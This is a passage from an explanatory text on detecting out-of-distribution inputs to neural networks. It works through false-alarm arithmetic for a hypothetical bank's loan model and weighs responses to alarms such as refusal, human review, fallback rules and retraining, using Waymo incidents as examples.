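For larger networks, even a classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the two groups when the images were similar. A real detector could not be trained this way, because nobody knows the unfamiliar images in advance. The features that separated the groups best also depended on the unfamiliar images, and features that helped to detect one collection could make another harder to detect.

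Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right. The network has low confidence on these photographs even though they are the kind of image it was trained on, and its confidence scores distinguished them from unfamiliar images only about 60 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues also tested common remedies:

- Training the network to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images helped it detect most other new classes. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered pictures of the classes it knew.
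- Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the unfamiliar images in use resembled those in training.
- Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate. More data from the same source can therefore make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

But the bank mainly wants to know whether a prediction is wrong, and some of this evidence is less worrying for that purpose. In one test, a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another used a cut-off that accepted 95 percent of familiar sentence pairs, and it also accepted more than 95 percent of pairs from SNLI, another collection. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the network may be right about many of those pairs. Low confidence on a photograph with several objects can also be a useful warning. Accepting the dogs is still a failure, because the network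 has no correct label for them.

Mahato and Ren also distinguish unusual inputs from inputs that cause failure. When they altered the colours of the camera images, the robot completed all 100 attempts, which is surprising because it failed 43 with normal images. An alarm for every unusual colour would have interrupted it unnecessarily. The bank should therefore test a detector as it tests a distance limit, by measuring the network's error at different detector scores.

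The bank cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to repayment from the inputs alone, so it also has to compare its predictions with actual outcomes for enough loans. Suppose the network predicts that 5 percent of a group will default, but the true rate has risen to 8 percent. Among 100 loans, the bank would see about 8 defaults instead of 5, which could easily happen by chance. Among 1,000 loans, it would see about 80 instead of 50, which is more than four standard deviations above the prediction. Missed first payments would give an earlier but less certain warning than defaults.

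### The arithmetic of alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive each day and 1 percent of them are out-of-distribution. A detector that catches 90 percent of these and flags 5 percent of the others gives

true alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, are real, and the detector misses 10 unfamiliar inputs. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 percent for half of the alarms to be real.

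Benchmark results are often worse than this example. The table applies some of them to the same 10,000 inputs:

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Scale on ImageNet, far images | 95 | 1,636 | 5.5% |
| Scale on ImageNet, near images | 95 | 5,917 | 1.6% |
| Confidence scores in Li and colleagues' tests | Fewer than 40 | 495 | Less than 7.5% |

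The last row uses an average over 14 image networks. A cut-off that flagged 5 percent of familiar images failed to flag more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

Requiring two detectors to agree would help a lot if their mistakes were independent. In that case, two detectors like the one in the example would give 81 true alarms and about 25 false ones. But scores from the same network often fail on the same inputs, and Li and colleagues found that combining distance and confidence scores did not consistently improve detection.

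False alarms also add up when a system makes many decisions in a row. If a task had 500 steps, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 99 percent. Mahato and Ren's monitor gave an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt with normal images, despite its 97.2 percent ranking score. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the robot often failed with normal images too.

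The total number of alarms can still be informative when most of them are false. If the share of unfamiliar inputs doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the expected number of alarms in the example rises from 585 to 670. The daily total usually varies by only about 23 by chance, so the bank would probably notice the change within a day. It could then examine a random sample of the alarms to find the cause.

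### What to do after an alarm

The bank can refuse to use the network's score, pass the case to a person, apply a simpler rule, or collect data and retrain the network.

Refusing to answer is easy and prevents a wrong prediction, but false alarms can be expensive. If the bank in the example turned away everyone flagged, it would lose 495 ordinary applicants a day, or $99,000 at a profit of $200 each. Refusing can also be unsafe, since a car that stops at an intersection can block an ambulance. Waymo suspended its service about an hour after confirmation requests began to rise sharply, and sped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back.

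It is often better to refuse in advance by limiting the conditions in which the system operates. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the software could slow the car after detecting standing water but then fail to stop it. Another alarm about the water would not have helped unless it made the car stop. That same day, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in bad weather, and it later recalled 3,791 of them.

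Passing cases to a person keeps the service running, but people need time and information to handle them. At five minutes each, 585 alarms take about 49 hours, or roughly six working days for one person. If the share of unfamiliar inputs rises to 10 percent, the total becomes 1,350 alarms a day. A team that can handle 600 a day then falls behind by another 750 each day, and more of the alarms are real. The blackout caused the same kind of overload. A post by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, says that when robotaxis block one another, helping each car separately may not clear the jam, and remote workers may have to move particular cars first.

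A simpler rule gives an immediate answer without adding to the queue. For example, drivers treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the bank might offer flagged applicants only a small loan. Such a rule is usually less accurate on ordinary cases, and it can also fail outside the conditions it was tested in. A formula fitted to the same past customers would have no more data behind it at a debt share of 0.8 than the network does. The bank could keep these loans small enough to afford the losses even if many of the borrowers default.

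Of these responses, only collecting data and retraining can extend the region where the network is reliable, but it is slow. If the network is wrong about 15 percent of flagged applicants, the bank needs around 200 known outcomes to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. If it lends $5,000 to each of 200 flagged applicants and a fifth of them repay nothing, it loses $200,000 and may wait years for the full results. Waymo had an interim software update for flooded roads ready on the day of the incident but was still developing a full remedy more than three weeks later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

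The bank can also use its alarms' distance scores to choose which data to collect. Software that searches for the best input can penalise distance, but Schweidtmann and colleagues note that researchers planning experiments have also rewarded it, to direct the search towards inputs they know little about. The bank could do this when choosing small trial loans, as long as it doesn't rely on the network's predictions for them. After retraining, it has to measure the error again and recompute the activation ranges, cut-offs and explanations, because the old ones were computed for the previous network.
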